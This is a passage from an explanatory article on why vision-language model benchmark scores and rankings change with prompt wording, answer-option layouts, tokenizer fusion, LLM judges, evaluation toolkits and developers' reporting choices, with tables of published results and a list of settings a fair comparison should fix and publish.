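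The other models were steadier. On ST-VQA and TextVQA, a variation changed the verdict on an average of 3–4% of questions for InternVL3-8B and 6–7% for Gemma-3-12B.

The changes on DocVQA and InfographicVQA were much larger, up to 29% of the verdicts for Gemma-3-12B, but these figures are doubtful. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all seven variations scored at least 5 points below the original prompt on DocVQA and at least 15 points below it on InfographicVQA, while several variations beat the original on the other four benchmarks. DocVQA and InfographicVQA are the two benchmarks that use ANLS, so perhaps the original answers got partial credit under ANLS and the new ones did not.

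A different answer after a change in the prompt doesn't prove that the wording caused it, because some models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) shows this with eye charts, asking models which way the symbols point. In its fast mode, Grok gave the same direction under two wordings on only 42% of the charts. But when two people gave it the same prompt on the same charts, the answers matched 50% of the time, so most of the disagreement between wordings was probably random. Claude's fast mode gave identical answers in both comparisons.

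### Forty-eight layouts for the same options

Multiple-choice questions seem safer, since the model only has to return a letter. Rosenthal and colleagues tested this with seven small models from 2023 to 2025 on five datasets. They combined four sets of option labels (A, a, 1 and I), four label formats ("A:", "A.", "A)" and "(A)") and three separators (line break, comma and semicolon), for 48 layouts per question. They rotated the options as in circular evaluation, but averaged accuracy over the rotations instead of requiring a correct answer in every rotation.

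The largest effects appeared on A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs. LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an accuracy of 42.4% with the dataset's standard layout, which uses lowercase letters in double brackets on separate lines. Its accuracy rose to 89.9% with uppercase letters with a dot, separated by commas, which moved it from second-lowest to first in the ranking.

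To score a point, an output had to match the label exactly. If the label was "A", then "A." was wrong. The published tables also give the share of outputs that were valid labels, which makes it possible to see how much of the damage comes from this rule:

| Model | "(a)", line breaks | Valid labels | Correct among valid labels | "A.", commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
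| Phi-4 | 82.6 | 100.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.7 | 96.2 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-3 | 78.1 | 100.0 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.3 | 54.0 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.4 | 47.5 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 88.6 | 73.8 |

When LLaVA-OneVision returned a valid label, it was right 89.3% of the time, almost the same as in the better layout. Almost all of the nearly 50-point drop therefore came from outputs the script could not match to an option. A script that extracted the answer from the output might have recovered many of them. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that failures to follow instructions play only a minor role in their results, which is true of most layouts but not of this one.

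Other drops occur even when nearly every output can be parsed. In a layout with dots and line breaks, LLaVA-OneVision scored 91.1% when the options were labelled with uppercase letters but 59.9% when they were labelled with Roman numerals. With Roman numerals, 99.4% of its outputs were valid labels, but it favoured certain numerals regardless of the options' content.

### How a letter disappears into its bracket

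Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the problem to the tokenizer, which cuts text into the tokens a language model processes. Its fixed vocabulary can include frequent combinations of characters as single tokens, so "(A)" may become "(A" and ")". The prompt asks the model to reply "A", but the token "A" never appears in front of an option, so the model must have learned that "(A" and "A" refer to the same thing.

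In layouts where the tokenizer fused the label, average accuracy was 43.4 points lower for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OneVision and 18.3 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 showed no drop. Gemma-3's tokenizer did not fuse the label in any of the 48 layouts, and Gemma-3 also varied least of the seven models.

MMMU and MMMU-Pro put their labels in double brackets, so Rosenthal and colleagues warn that brackets could also affect scores on these widely used tests. The effect was smaller for uppercase letters than for lowercase ones. On A-OKVQA with line breaks, changing "A." to "(A)" lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score by 0.3 points and Qwen2-VL's by 7.6.

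Some labels work better than others even when they stay whole, which fusion does not explain. How often a model saw a label in training doesn't seem to explain it either, because the names of Greek letters, which rarely label options, worked about as well as ordinary letters and better than numbers or Roman numerals. Rosenthal and colleagues also examined the attention heads of Qwen2.5-VL and similar models, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Accuracy was higher with labels for which certain heads concentrated more clearly on one option. The correlation was 0.93, but it rests on only four or five sets of labels.

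### Larger and newer models

Size reduces the problem for some models only. Rosenthal and colleagues ran larger models on V*Bench, which has about 190 questions about high-resolution images:

| Model | Lowest of 48 layouts | Highest of 48 layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.3 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2 | 61.4 |
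| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6 | 71.8 |

The swings of 3 to 9 points are much smaller than LLaVA-OneVision's, but they are as large as many of the differences developers report between models. The 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL beat the 32B version in 7 of the 48 layouts. In the Gemma and GPT-5.2 families, the larger model always scored higher because the score gap between sizes was wider than the swing. None of these models is among the leaders of late 2026, whose scores may vary less.

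### Sixty-one ways to ask for a letter

The instruction around the answer options also affects accuracy. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten models with 61 prompts on MMStar, MMMU-Pro and MVBench, a multiple-choice test about videos. The prompt variations included small formatting changes, bad punctuation, threats of a penalty and the promise of a $100 tip. For some models and prompts, accuracy shifted by up to 15%.

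Unreadable answers cannot explain these shifts. Ismithdeen and colleagues extracted answers with a script, which they checked by hand on MMStar for two models. The script found the letter a person would have inferred in 99.7% of one model's outputs and 99.3% of the other's. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of the open models' MMStar scores was less than 0.3 points.

Not all 61 prompts are neutral, however. One tells the model to act as a careless student who misses visual details, and another tells it that option A has a 25% chance of being right. A model that scores lower after such a prompt may simply be following it. Ismithdeen and colleagues therefore also report a trimmed mean, which leaves out the best and worst 10% of the prompts. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, this changed the order of the leading models:

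| Model | Plain prompt | Trimmed mean over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 57.8 |

GPT-4o trailed the open InternVL model by almost six points with the plain prompt, but the two were level when scores were averaged over prompts. The plain prompt generally suited open models, while GPT-4o did better with more detailed instructions on all three benchmarks. Using one simple prompt for every model can therefore unintentionally favour open models.

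### When the judge changes

An LLM judge avoids the problem of exact matching, but the choice of judge becomes part of the test. Even rerunning the same judge can change the results. When Ishraq and colleagues did this on the same 802 answers in their work on VistaQA, 3 verdicts changed. In *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a benchmark on logistics hazards, a judge using random sampling repeated its verdicts more than 93% of the time on 100 open-ended questions and agreed with human experts on more than 87%.

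Ishraq and colleagues also replaced a compressed copy of their judge with the full version of the same model. This changed 56 of 1,157 verdicts (4.8%), 27 in their system's favour and 29 against it, so the overall score moved by only 0.26 points and their systems kept the same ranking. The changes were less balanced within groups of questions. On the 314 questions about absent things, the full judge changed 19 verdicts from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, which lowered answer accuracy by 5 points. On the other questions, accuracy rose by almost 2 points.

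Switching to a different judge model usually has a larger effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models grade the same 600 text-only question-and-answer pairs with reference answers provided. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, though this somewhat overstates their accuracy because their own majority verdict decided most of the correct labels. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors that came from accepting a wrong answer, differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between judge models.

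If a judge errs on a share e of the answers and its leniency is L, it wrongly adds eL to the benchmark score and wrongly removes e(1 − L), so the score is off by e(2L − 1). If two equally accurate judges each err on 3.5% of the answers but differ in leniency by 56.1 points, their scores differ by 2 × 0.035 × 0.561, or about 3.9 points.

A shift like this is harmless if it affects every model equally, but sometimes it doesn't. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark of young children's nonverbal behaviour, compares two judges on the same open-ended descriptions. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, Keye-VL 1.5 scores 1.3 for similarity to the reference and Qwen3-VL-32B itself scores 0.9. With GPT-5 as the judge, they score 1.4 and 1.5. These two models change places, although the paper calls the ranking stable. The Qwen judge also gave its own answers a lower score than GPT-5 did, whereas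 the usual worry is that judges favour themselves.

In other cases, judges agree well. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), two GPT-5 models and two Gemini 2.5 models graded 250 VLM responses with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The wording of the judge's prompt can change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the same judge and reworded its instructions in five ways. Models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings on SQuAD v2, a text-only reading test with short answers, but in none on MT-Bench, a test of open conversation.

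A newer judge does not necessarily fix the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and several successive releases of MiniMax's models. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust gain. Stronger judges still favoured long answers and particular answer positions, but less so.

### Why rankings survive one change and not the other

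Ye and colleagues found that rankings mostly survive rescoring, while Rosenthal and colleagues found frequent reversals. These results are compatible because two models swap ranks only when a change shifts one model's score relative to the other's by more than the gap between them. On ST-VQA, rescoring raised the scores of all four open models by 7.5 to 10.8 points, so no model gained more than 3.3 points on another. The layout change on A-OKVQA raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by 47 points and lowered Qwen2.5-VL's by 0.7.

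Studies that make more comparisons are also more likely to find changes in ranking. Ye and colleagues compared four models under two scoring rules, while Rosenthal and colleagues compared seven under 48 layouts, which gave close pairs many more chances to swap places. Models with a clear lead usually kept it. Qwen2.5-VL came first in every layout on MMBench and V*Bench, and in 47 of the 48 on HRBench-4K, another high-resolution test.

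Model rankings can also change on free-text benchmarks. In the short-answer study, the prompt that lowered Qwen2.5-VL's TextVQA score to 25.8% would almost certainly have moved it from first place to last among the four open models. The answer format matters less than whether an experiment changes the scoring or the prompt. Rescoring leaves the models' outputs unchanged, while reprompting changes them, and models differ widely in how they react to a prompt.

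Multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same questions can also rank models differently. Rosenthal and colleagues removed the options and had an LLM judge mark the free-text answers. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.67 on V*Bench and 0.52 on HRBench-4K, where 0.52 corresponds to 16 of 21 pairs in the same order. On A-OKVQA it was 0.09, close to the average of 0 for random orders. They did not systematically check the judge against people, so some of the disagreement may come from the judge's mistakes.

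### Scoring rules in a capability profile

Undercounting does the most damage in a capability suite, because the suite places scores from different rules side by side. The four open models in the short-answer study averaged 75.5 on ST-VQA and 92.0 on the machine-written chart questions. A profile based on these scores would show a gap of 16.6 points between reading text in photographs and reading charts. After the judge's corrections, the averages are 84.6 and 92.2 and the gap is 7.6 points, so more than half of the apparent weakness in reading text came from the scoring.

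The prompt can distort a profile even more. With the instruction that ended in "Provide a brief, exact answer", Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.8% on TextVQA and 67.7% on the machine-written chart questions. Those scores alone would suggest that it can read charts but can barely read signs. With "Give only the final short answer", it scored 89.2% and 95.3%.

Comparing several models on one ability is safer than comparing one model's abilities, since all the models then face the same rule. The prompt must still suit each model. Rosenthal and colleagues tried choosing the best layout for each model on one small benchmark and using it on the others. This improved the worst cases, raising LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on A-OKVQA by 48 points over the standard layout. But on V*Bench, the layouts chosen on HRBench-4K scored a point lower on average than the standard one.

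## The same model under different evaluation toolkits

When a researcher changes only the prompt, a change in the score comes from the prompt or from chance. Score differences between evaluation toolkits are harder to interpret because switching toolkits can change the image size, prompt, answer length, parser and metric all at once, under the same benchmark name.

Two open-source toolkits are widely used to evaluate VLMs. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that covers more than 335 benchmarks and 450 model configurations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) built the other, lmms-eval, described in *LMMs-Eval*, because model developers were writing their own evaluation code. Their data preparation, answer processing and metrics differed, so published scores were not directly comparable.

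### Six stages and their defaults

| Stage | VLMEvalKit | lmms-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One file per benchmark, with a question and its image on each line | A task file names a dataset on the Hugging Face site and a split |
| Images | Some models' configurations set size limits | A function in the task file prepares the image |
| Prompt | One template per benchmark, unless the model has its own | Wording in the task file, with variants for some models |
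| Decoding | Settings in the model's configuration | Settings in the task file, which the user can override |
| Answer extraction | Exact matching, then a language model | Depends on the task |
| Metric | Usually the benchmark's original rule | Listed in the task file |

**Data.** Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different questions. VLMEvalKit's main leaderboard uses the validation split of MMMU and the "mini-test" split of MathVista, so its scores are not comparable with scores on the full test sets.

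According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the toolkit sets limits of 1,280 to 16,384 visual tokens per image for the Qwen models up to Qwen2.5-VL, while Qwen's official demo uses 256 to 1,280. A page scanned at 2,480 by 3,508 pixels needs about 11,100 tokens of 28 by 28 pixels, so VLMEvalKit keeps it at full size. The demo's limits shrink it to about a third of its width and height, so a letter 30 pixels high becomes 10 pixels high. According to VLMEvalKit's documentation, the larger limits help with documents.

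Some older models accept only one image. By default, VLMEvalKit gives these models the first image and all the text. On a question that compares two pictures, such a model receives only one of them, so a low score looks like a weakness in comparing images.

VLMEvalKit's standard multiple-choice prompt contains a hint (if there is one), the question, the options labelled "A.", "B." and so on, and an instruction to select the correct answer. If a model has its own prompt function, that function overrides this template. Qwen2-VL and InternVL have such functions for many types of benchmark, so two models in the same leaderboard column may have received different prompts.

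lmms-eval allows similar exceptions. LMMs-Eval's *Task Configuration* uses MME, a yes/no benchmark, as its example. Most models get the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", and Qwen-VL gets only "Answer:".

The MME file also turns off random sampling and stops the output after 16 tokens. That is enough for "yes", but a model that reasons before answering would reach the limit before giving its answer unless the user raised it. Some models, including LLaVA, get different scores with different batch sizes (how many questions the model processes together), so the documentation recommends a batch size of 1 for final results.

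The software a toolkit runs on also matters. *VLMEvalKit: A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models* recommends different versions of the Transformers library for different models, from 4.33.0 for the first Qwen models to 5.2.0 or later for Qwen3.5. A tester who runs both in one installation will use a version that isn't recommended for at least one of them.

**Answer extraction.** VLMEvalKit first looks for an option's letter or text in the output. If that fails, it uses a language model to pick the option that best matches the output. This step needs an access key for the language model. Without one, the toolkit uses exact matching alone, so two people with the same version can get different scores from identical outputs. A change in August 2025 sent more outputs to the language model, which slightly raised multiple-choice scores.

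Reasoning models write a long draft before the answer, and the toolkits treat that draft differently. lmms-eval removes text between the usual reasoning markers before scoring, according to LMMs-Eval's *User Guide*. In VLMEvalKit, the user has to turn this on. According to VLMEvalKit's documentation, a spreadsheet cell holds at most 32,767 characters. If outputs are saved in a spreadsheet, a longer one loses its end, where the final answer usually is, so the user needs to choose another file format to keep it.

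Another method needs no extraction. The tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the most probable one as its answer. On the apple question from the first section, this gives a definite choice even for a model that would have written "I can see four apples". lmms-eval supports this method for some benchmarks, while VLMEvalKit has every model write its answer. VLMEvalKit's developers cite having every model write its answer as one reason the toolkit does not aim to reproduce the exact figures in benchmark papers.

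Toolkits can use different main metrics for the same questions. EvalScope, another toolkit, uses lmms-eval's copy of POPE, the yes/no test for hallucinated objects, but makes F1 the main score instead of accuracy. If half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67%, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

*FlagEvalMM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the program that runs the model from the server that scores the answers, so the two can use different software. It keeps the original prompts and scoring methods of the public datasets, which makes each score easier to compare with the benchmark's own paper, but the prompt style still varies between datasets. It ranks models by their average rank instead of their average score.

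### One model, two toolkits

In *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much these differences change scores. Their system, OmniEvaluator, connects several existing toolkits, including VLMEvalKit and lmms-eval, so that one model can be evaluated with all of them.

They tested two small Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on five benchmarks. Each benchmark ran in both toolkits with two prompts. The "own" prompt is the toolkit's usual instruction for that benchmark, such as to answer with a single word. The "uniform" prompt replaces it with one vague sentence for every benchmark, which asks for an answer "in an appropriate format". These are the official scores for four of the benchmarks, with the gap between the highest and lowest in the last column:

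| Benchmark | Model | lmms-eval, own | lmms-eval, uniform | VLMEvalKit, own | VLMEvalKit, uniform | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | 3B | 82.2 | 82.1 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 56.6 |
| OCRBench | 7B | 80.5 | 83.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 58.0 |
| POPE | 3B | 88.8 | 59.2 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 29.6 |
| POPE | 7B | 88.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| MMStar | 3B | 57.1 | 51.0 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 6.1 |
| MMStar | 7B | 62.7 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 14.8 |
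| RealWorldQA | 3B | 64.6 | 64.4 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 2.0 |
| RealWorldQA | 7B | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 0.7 |

The 7B model's fall from 88.4 to 0.0 on POPE is the easiest to explain. With lmms-eval's own prompt, the model answered "Yes". With the uniform prompt, it answered "Yes, there is a snowboard in the image" and then described the rider. Both answers are equally correct, but lmms-eval's script gave the longer one no credit. VLMEvalKit's script can find a "yes" inside a sentence, so its scores hardly changed. The 3B model still scored 59.2 in lmms-eval, so many of its answers must have been in a form the script accepted.

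The problem also occurs outside lmms-eval. On GQA, the scene-graph benchmark, the 7B model scored 70.1 in VLMEvalKit with the usual prompt and 0.9 with the uniform one. With the uniform prompt, it wrote "The ground in the picture is brown" where the reference answer was "brown".

On OCRBench, changing the toolkit shifted the score by more than 50 points, while changing the prompt had almost no effect. A separate check accepted about 85% of the outputs in both toolkits, so the loss happened in scoring. Lee and colleagues attribute it to differences between the parsers but do not identify the faulty step. Seen alone, the score of 25.6 would wrongly suggest that the model can barely read. VLMEvalKit does not normally produce such low OCRBench scores, since Duan and colleagues list results between 807 and 950 out of 1,000 for the ten best models on their leaderboard.

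The changes can also reverse a ranking. The 7B model beats the 3B model on MMStar by 5.6 to 7.9 points in three of the four columns, but trails it by 3.1 points with lmms-eval and the uniform prompt.

The uniform prompt is artificial because few testers would ask for "an appropriate format" on a yes/no benchmark. When each toolkit uses its own prompt, the two toolkits' scores agree to within about three points on POPE, MMStar and RealWorldQA. The table is therefore strong evidence that a benchmark's prompt and scoring script work only as a pair, but weak evidence that careful published scores are off by 50 points.

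### A small model as the judge

To reduce the spread, Lee and colleagues trained a verifier, a small language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the model's output, but not the image, and classifies the output as correct or incorrect. The verifier has about 0.6 billion parameters and runs without a graphics card, so it costs almost nothing to use. Checking 129,626 answers once with GPT-5.5 would cost about $324, and developers repeat such checks at every stage of training.

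The verifier scored the same outputs as the official scripts. These are the gaps between the highest and lowest of the four results:

| Benchmark | Model | Spread of official scores | Spread of verifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 3B | 42.3 | 1.9 |
| GQA | 7B | 69.2 | 2.9 |
| OCRBench | 3B | 56.6 | 0.4 |
| OCRBench | 7B | 58.0 | 1.2 |
| POPE | 3B | 29.6 | 2.5 |
| POPE | 7B | 88.4 | 4.4 |
| MMStar | 3B | 6.1 | 1.7 |
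| MMStar | 7B | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 3B | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| RealWorldQA | 7B | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With the verifier, the median spread falls from about 36 points to 2. The verifier works because most of the points were lost on correct answers in an unexpected form. It treats "brown" and "The ground in the picture is brown" as the same answer.

A verifier cannot correct a wrong answer. On MMStar, the 7B model scored 47.9 under lmms-eval's own script with the uniform prompt, and the verifier gave the same outputs 48.0. In the other three conditions, the verifier gave 61.5 to 62.3. The script had therefore missed few answers that the verifier would accept, and the outputs must have been worse. The model may have chosen wrong options more often or written answers that identified no option, and comparing the saved answers question by question would show which. The prompt's vague sentence cannot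 be the whole cause, because the same sentence in VLMEvalKit lowered the model's score by only a point. Something else in lmms-eval's setup must have interacted with it, but Lee and colleagues do not say what.

A steady score can also be wrong. On 1,566 answers that people had checked, the verifier was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, 84.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 90.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. The margin of error is about 1.8 points, so the verifier is level with Claude Haiku 4.5 and clearly behind Claude Opus 4.8. The test prioritized disputed answers, so accuracy on ordinary ones is probably higher.

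It makes mistakes in both directions. On GQA, VLMEvalKit's script accepted 70.4% of the 3B model's answers and the verifier accepted 64.7%, so at least 5.7% of all answers were counted as right by the script but rejected by the verifier. On a POPE question whose reference was "Yes", the 7B model returned coordinates labelled "bottle" instead of a yes or no. The script marked this wrong. The verifier accepted it, which was generous because it could not check whether the coordinates pointed at a bottle. Lee and colleagues recommend using the verifier alongside a benchmark's official metric, which they still treat as the reference when the intended prompt is used.

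### A leading model with 15.2%

OmniEvaluator also has a public dashboard for choosing between models. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 15.2% on AI2D, the set of school-science diagrams, where random guessing would score about 25%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores 90.7%, and even Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scores 79.1%.

MMGist shows the opposite order. Yuan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of their 27 models, averaging 66.8 over seven abilities, compared with 52.7 for Flash-Lite. It also led with 82.3 on diagrams and text reading, which combines questions from AI2D and OCRBench. Since Gemini 3.1 Pro can answer the AI2D questions left after filtering, lack of ability does not explain why it fails 85% of the full test.

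The dashboard gives Gemini 3.1 Pro low scores on several benchmarks: 13.3% on MMBench, 28.4% on HallusionBench, 35.7% on InfographicVQA and 36.0% on DocVQA. Something went wrong in that evaluation, but Lee and colleagues do not explain the scores, and their paper's main table of image results omits the model. The raw outputs would show what went wrong. VLMEvalKit's documentation recommends reading the saved answers as the first step after any unexpected result, before trusting the number.

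The dashboard's Claude scores follow the expected order on MMBench, with Opus 4.8 at 90.4, Sonnet 4.6 at 84.6 and Haiku 4.5 at 82.3. On DocVQA the order is reversed, with Haiku at 78.2, Sonnet at 61.4 and Opus at 45.6. InfographicVQA shows the same reversal, and Opus's score of 17.5 is about 40 points below that of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Both of these benchmarks use ANLS, which gives little or no credit to a correct answer inside a long sentence. This could explain the reversal if the larger Claude models wrote longer answers, but the paper does not show their outputs. In CC-OCR v2, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 was among the better models at answering questions about documents.

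A buyer could easily accept Opus's 45.6 on DocVQA as a real weakness, because it does not look suspicious the way a score below chance does.

Standardized evaluation code has produced outliers. In the results that Zhang and colleagues published with lmms-eval, Qwen-VL-Chat scores 60.1 on ChartQA but 1.7 on RealWorldQA, where the other 20 models score between 25.5 and 73.8. Running every model through the same pipeline does not guarantee that the pipeline works for every model.

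### What developers choose to report

Developers select the tests in their own reports, and outsiders cannot always repeat them. Lee and colleagues counted the benchmarks in the technical reports of five models that handle text, images, audio and video, and checked how many of them OmniEvaluator supports through its four evaluation frameworks:

| Model | Benchmarks reported | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
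| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56 | 47 | 84% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 65 | 50 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 72 | 54 | 75% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 62 | 49 | 79% |
| HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Omni-8B | 28 | 28 | 100% |

Alibaba's list of benchmarks grew with each version of Qwen-Omni, but the share that outsiders can rerun in OmniEvaluator fell. For the quarter that OmniEvaluator does not support, they have to rely on Alibaba's figures or set up separate code for each test. The only model with full coverage comes from NAVER, which built OmniEvaluator. These counts include audio and video tests. OmniEvaluator may support a benchmark without reproducing the developer's prompt.

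Reports on Anthropic's models show why scores should be published with their test conditions. Readers can allow for the effects of tools and a new grading model on Claude Mythos 5's chart scores only because the reports mention both.

Two developers' scores are not directly comparable if only one model used tools, or if the models ran at different reasoning settings. In MMGist, five commercial models averaged 50.1 at low effort, 52.6 at medium and 53.9 at high. The models ranked sixth to ninth by their average over abilities are within four points of one another, so a developer that reported only its high-effort score could gain several places.

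### What a fair comparison must fix and publish

Zhang and colleagues argue that there is no single best setup, but that a comparison needs one fixed setup for all models. The evidence in this and earlier sections suggests what it has to include:

| What to fix and publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Dataset version and split | A validation split and a test split contain different questions |
| Image size limits and number of images | A scanned page can shrink to a third of its width |
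| Full prompt, including any model-specific wording | The 7B model fell from 88.4 to 0.0 on POPE |
| Reasoning setting, output limit and tools | Tools added 7.3 points for Claude Mythos 5 on ChartMuseum |
| Sampling settings and number of runs | One random run can differ from the next |
| Parser, judge model and judge prompt | The 3B model scored 82.2 or 25.6 on OCRBench |
| Metric and how it combines items | Always answering "yes" can give 50% accuracy or 67% F1 |
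| Toolkit and library versions | A change to VLMEvalKit raised multiple-choice scores |
| Every raw and scored answer | Others can find faults and rescore without running the model again |

The toolkits can already record most of this with little effort. lmms-eval's task file and the exact version of the code are meant to let another researcher repeat a run. Its logs can store each question's prompt, the raw output and the cleaned output that the script scored. OmniEvaluator saves the configuration and all the answers with every result. NVIDIA distributes VLMEvalKit as a container, which packages the toolkit with its libraries, and publishes a digest, a long code that identifies the exact package.

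MMGist comes close to this standard. Yuan and colleagues asked every question eight times at a temperature of 1.0, with the same output limit for all models. Every model had to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and one script extracted the answers for all benchmarks. Commercial models with adjustable reasoning ran at the "medium" setting.

Even this does not make the conditions equal, because each company defines "medium" for its own models, and one company's medium may use several times as many tokens as another's. Reporting the tokens used or the cost per question would let readers see the difference. The boxed format also favours models whose training included it.

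### The case for giving each model its own prompt

If a common prompt matches the format in one model's training data but not another's, part of the gap between their scores comes from familiarity with the format. VLMEvalKit's developers accept this argument, since they encourage other developers to add their own templates. lmms-eval also keeps each model's chat template, the fixed markup around a user's message that the model learned in training. This is generally considered fair, and allowing each model its preferred instruction is a small further step.

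A company that builds a product on a VLM will adjust the prompt until it works, so it wants to know what each model can do after that adjustment. A prompt shared by all models may understate a model's ability, as the plain prompt did with GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro.

A developer who tries many prompts on the test itself and reports the best result will overstate the model's ability, even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose a developer tries 48 equally good prompts, and each measured score has an independent random error of one point. The highest score will be about 2.2 points too high on average. A competitor that tried only one prompt does not have its score inflated in this way. Rosenthal and colleagues found that a prompt that works well on one test does not always work well on another.

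Testers can allow separate prompts without this bias if they give every model the same number of attempts, choose each model's prompt using questions outside the test, and publish the prompts. They can then report each model's score with its own prompt next to its score with the common prompt. A large gap between the two means the model needs careful prompting, which matters to a buyer whose customers will type their own questions.
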